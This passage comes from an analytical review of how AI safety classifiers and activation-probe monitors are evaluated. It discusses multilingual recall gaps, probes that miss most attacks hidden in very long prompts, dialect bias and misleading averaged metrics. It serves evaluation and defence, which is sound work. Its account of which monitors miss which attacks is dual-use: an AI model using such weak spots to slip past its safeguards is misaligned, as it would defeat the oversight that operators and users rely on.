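|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Average F1 and average recall | None | Yes | Not in the main results | No | Yes |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Mean AUC | 1% | Only on synthetic texts | Partly, by data set | Only up to about 200 words | Yes |
| Kramár and colleagues | Weighted error | Differs between classifiers | No | Cyberattacks only | Yes | Yes |
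| Stranisci and colleagues | Flag rate by group mentioned | No recall given | English only | For some of the flags | No | Web text only |

Only McKenzie and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Their headline result is a mean AUC of about 0.92 over six test sets for their best probe, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent the probe catches only 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations. The best language model they tested catches 55 per cent at the same rate. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. The probe has a higher AUC than Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model prompted to do the same job, but lower recall at that false-positive rate.

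Kumar and colleagues calculate recall on collections of only unsafe texts, so these figures don't measure false alarms. Kramár and colleagues choose each probe's threshold to minimize the weighted error on validation data. The resulting false-positive rates on short ordinary traffic range from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent, so the probes' miss rates are hard to compare directly.

Some newer benchmarks guard against these problems. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 multilingual guard models, reports recall and the false-positive rate next to F1. It highlights a low false-positive rate only if recall is at least 0.5, because otherwise a filter that flagged nothing would rank best on that measure. *SingGuard* (2026) reports accuracy, precision and recall separately because several of the filters it tests rarely flag text in languages other than English, which gives them high precision and inflated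 accuracy but very low recall.

None of the four evaluations in the table reports results for long conversations in languages other than English. Google has used Kramár and colleagues' work in the probes that now monitor Gemini, but their paper gives no error rates for those probes on real attacks.

### A filter that is strong in English and weak elsewhere

Kumar and colleagues tested each filter on English texts and on multilingual versions of the same benchmarks. RTP-LX contains toxic prompts, and MultiJail contains harmful requests. The table shows F1 scores as percentages and uses one of the paper's two sets of labels for MultiJail.

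| | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, multilingual | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 91.8 | 50.5 | 89.2 | 41.8 |
| MD-Judge | 85.3 | 38.6 | 91.2 | 38.5 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 84.2 | 83.2 | 90.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.5 | 44.9 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard (larger Qwen version) | 91.3 | 83.2 | 93.9 | 86.4 |

DuoGuard scores higher than Llama Guard 3 on both benchmarks in English, so someone who tested only in English would prefer it. But on the multilingual version of MultiJail, Llama Guard 3 leads by 36 points. Harder texts can't fully explain DuoGuard's drop, because the scores of Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Defensive fall much less on the same texts.

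Three quite different filters, including Aegis-Defensive and PolyGuard, have exactly the same multilingual RTP-LX score, 83.21, which may be a copying error. The MultiJail results don't have this problem and show the same weakness in DuoGuard.

The gap is even wider for recall on individual languages. DuoGuard catches 93.7 per cent of the texts in an English toxicity collection but only 0.7 per cent of those in a Ukrainian one. Aegis-Defensive catches 80.3 and 62.8 per cent. If a pooled test had 5 per cent of its toxic texts in Ukrainian and the rest in English, DuoGuard would still have the higher recall, at about 89 per cent compared with 79 per cent for Aegis-Defensive.

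DuoGuard's developers evaluated it on only four widely used languages, so the Ukrainian result is better evidence of where people should use it than of how well it was built. But a filter can also do poorly in a language it was designed to cover. Thai is one of PolyGuard's 17 languages, yet the larger Qwen version catches only 46.5 per cent of a collection of toxic Thai tweets. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, its F1 falls from 72.1 in English to 35.3 in the multilingual version, where no filter in the comparison scores above 45.

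Rankings can also reverse from one kind of harm to another. Google's moderation service catches 98.0 per cent of a collection of toxic comments but 27.2 per cent of Salad-Data, a collection of harmful requests. The larger Qwen version of PolyGuard catches 83.5 per cent of the comments and 97.1 per cent of the requests. A polite request for help with a crime may contain no rude words, so a filter for toxic language can easily miss it. Kumar and colleagues do not report recall for each kind of harm in their main results, and comparing collections is only a rough substitute because they also differ in style and length.

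The averages in the same comparison are less reliable than they look because some classifiers lack results for two of the eight collections. PolyGuard's average recall is 81.3 per cent over all eight, and Aegis-Defensive's is 78.0 per cent over six. On those six, PolyGuard averages 77.0 per cent, slightly below Aegis-Defensive. Perspective API, a service that scores toxicity, also has six results. They average 49.5 per cent, but the paper prints 37.1, which matches the average if the two missing results are counted as zero. Readers can detect this only because the paper also prints the result for each collection.

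### A probe that fails on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short texts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The table gives results for some of the classifiers, in per cent. The three Gemini models are ordinary language models that read the prompt and classify it.

| | Weighted error | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
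|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 13.4 | 0.2 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 2.64 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe | 3.53 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 55.4 | 0.2 |
| Rolling attention probe with 20 heads, using maximums | 4.50 | 0.0 | 6.5 |

The weighted error hides how often the ordinary attention probe misses long attacks. The probe misses 88 per cent of them, yet its weighted error is lower than that of two classifiers that catch far more.

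The published totals match the weights of 50, 5 and 2 if one first averages the error rates within each of the three types. Five kinds of attack share the 5 points for misses: short attacks, long attacks, attacks spread over several turns, and two sets of prompts adapted to get past safeguards. The weights add up to 57, so each kind has 1/57 of the total weight, and a probe that missed every long attack would add only 1.75 percentage points to its score.

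In an earlier version of the score, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the attention probe tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.94 per cent, although it missed 92.2 per cent of long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4 per cent. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 1/53, or 1.89 per cent, and several of the probes did worse. The researchers changed the weight when they saw how many attacks the probes were missing. They report both sets of results, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first with the new weights and eighth with the old ones.

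The attention probe averages the scores of individual tokens, using weights learned in training. It fails on long prompts because many harmless tokens can together outweigh a few harmful ones. Suppose 20 tokens of a prompt are harmful and score 5, the rest score −1, and each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 4.7, above the threshold of 0. In a prompt of a million tokens, the harmless ones have 98 per cent of the total weight and the average is −0.9, so the probe does not flag the prompt.

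Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but one stray high score among a million harmless tokens can then cause a false alarm. One probe that used maximums wrongly flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. The rolling-means probe compromises by averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average. In the example, a window with one stray token scoring 5 and nine scoring −1 has a plain average of −0.4, which is below the threshold, while ten harmful tokens in a row average 5.

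Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem, but training then took 22 times as much compute. The researchers preferred the rolling-means design, which they trained only on shorter texts.

The gap is smaller when the results are split by number of turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the rolling-means probe both miss 8.6 per cent of short attacks. On conversations that turn harmful over several turns, Flash misses 13.5 per cent and the probe 26.3 per cent. The false-positive rates for harmless conversations with several turns are uncertain. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 such conversations. If so, the probe's rate of 11.5 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 22 per cent.

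McKenzie and colleagues looked for similar gaps by training their probe on one subset of synthetic texts and testing it on others. They found that language, length and tone had no significant effect on accuracy. But the languages were English, French, German and Hindi, and the longest texts had about 200 words. These results are compatible with those from Gemini, where the prompts were thousands of times longer. They suggest that probes remain accurate across ordinary differences in length, but they don't show how probes perform at extreme lengths.

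Their results depend on the source of the data. On a set of texts about mental health, kept out of development, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models in the comparison. On another held-out set, of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the probes did better than every language model except the largest. The researchers do not know why the probes were so weak on mental health. A company that runs a counselling service could not learn of this weakness from a mean AUC of 0.92.

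### False alarms on harmless dialects and identities

Pooled false-positive rates can similarly hide higher rates for particular groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that widely used hate-speech data sets linked features of African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, with toxicity. Models trained on these data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter data sets.

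Sap and colleagues also told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. These annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the labels were part of the problem. An evaluator who tests a filter against such labels will count some of its false alarms as correct and underestimate the false-positive rate for the dialect.

Recent measurements still show the problem. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots a toxicity model's false-positive rate against its threshold. The rate is higher for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes, so moving a shared threshold would not remove the gap.

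*Not Safe for All* (2026) tests filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One text filter flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English, which many Mexican Americans speak, 28.3 percentage points more often than harmless prompts in standard American English. If 1 per cent of harmless prompts were in Chicano English, the gap would raise the pooled false-positive rate by less than 0.3 points. The gap was close to zero for Indian English, and a safeguard that steers the image generator itself was robust to dialect. The researchers also compared the dialects with a similar amount of typing errors, to check whether any unusual spelling would have the same effect, and found that the errors did not account for the gap.

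Stranisci and colleagues looked at mentions of groups instead of dialects. They ran three guard models on English sentences from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The table shows the percentage of sentences each model flagged.

| | Sentences mentioning transgender people | Sentences mentioning cisgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1 | 21.5 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 | 33.0 |
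| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 | 43.6 |

These are flag rates, not false-positive rates, since some of the sentences may be harmful. They are also far higher than they would be on ordinary text, because the researchers calculated them on sentences that an older filter, such as a list of banned words, had already flagged. The guard models flagged between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent of sentences that no older filter had flagged.

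In the study's largest gap, Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9 per cent of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2 per cent for other regions. This gap is harder to interpret because 99.3 per cent of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans also contained a term from a list of sexual vocabulary. The surrounding words may therefore explain much of the difference. A fairer test would change only the group named in a sentence.

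Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 per cent of those that a guard model flagged. This suggests many false alarms, but it does not mean that guard models have a precision of 9 per cent in use, because the researchers chose sentences on which the filters disagreed and asked whether to remove a document from a collection, not whether a chatbot should block a message.

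Filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. Among sentences that passed the older filters, about two-thirds of Llama Guard 3's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity or the representation of groups. Some of a filter's apparent errors may come from judging it against a different definition of harm.

### When is an average enough?

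An operator who filters millions of conversations needs the average false-positive rate to forecast how many reviewers or how much computing power the false alarms will require. This forecast is fairly reliable if the test traffic resembles real traffic, because people with harmless questions have no reason to look for inputs that the filter wrongly flags.

A single score also lets researchers compare many versions of a classifier. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. For this search they scored each design by its worst weighted error instead of an average, and they included long prompts. Applying the weights from that search to the final test results gives 3.5 for the ordinary attention probe and 0.7 for the best AlphaEvolve design, where lower is better. Their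 averages were much closer, at 3.53 and 2.53 per cent. A single score can therefore expose the failure on long prompts, but only if its designers already know that length matters and account for it.

An operator who looked only at the weighted error would have made a good choice in this comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error. Its highest miss rate on any one kind of attack is 20.7 per cent, which is lower than the highest miss rate of any other classifier that wrongly flags less than 2 per cent of long harmless prompts.

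Other safeguards may also catch what one classifier misses. Kramár and colleagues combined probes with language models by letting the probe decide clear cases and sending uncertain ones to the language model. The best combinations had lower error than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars overlap, and they used the language model for less than a tenth of the prompts. The combination still misses an attack if the probe scores it low enough to count as a clear case, because the prompt is never sent to the language model.

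Running two classifiers on every request avoids that problem, but it helps less than one would expect from their average miss rates if both fail on the same kind of input. Suppose an operator runs two filters, each with filter A's miss rates of 2 per cent on the common kind of harmful request and 90 per cent on the rare kind, or 6.4 per cent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind, both filters miss 81 per cent of the rare requests and 4.1 per cent of all harmful ones. That is about ten times the 0.4 per cent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

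The Gemini results show why an operator needs the separate figures to choose a second classifier. If the classifiers' errors on long attacks were independent, 49 per cent of those attacks would get past both the attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, while 5 per cent would get past both the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An average miss rate is least reliable when people look for a classifier's weak spots, because their attacks need not come in the same proportions as in the test. The attention probe misses 36 per cent of attacks when the five kinds count equally, but it would miss 88 per cent if an attacker discovered its weakness and used only that kind. Attackers can also try attacks that the test does not include. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the classifier, and every method they tested missed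 at least some of the publicly known attacks.
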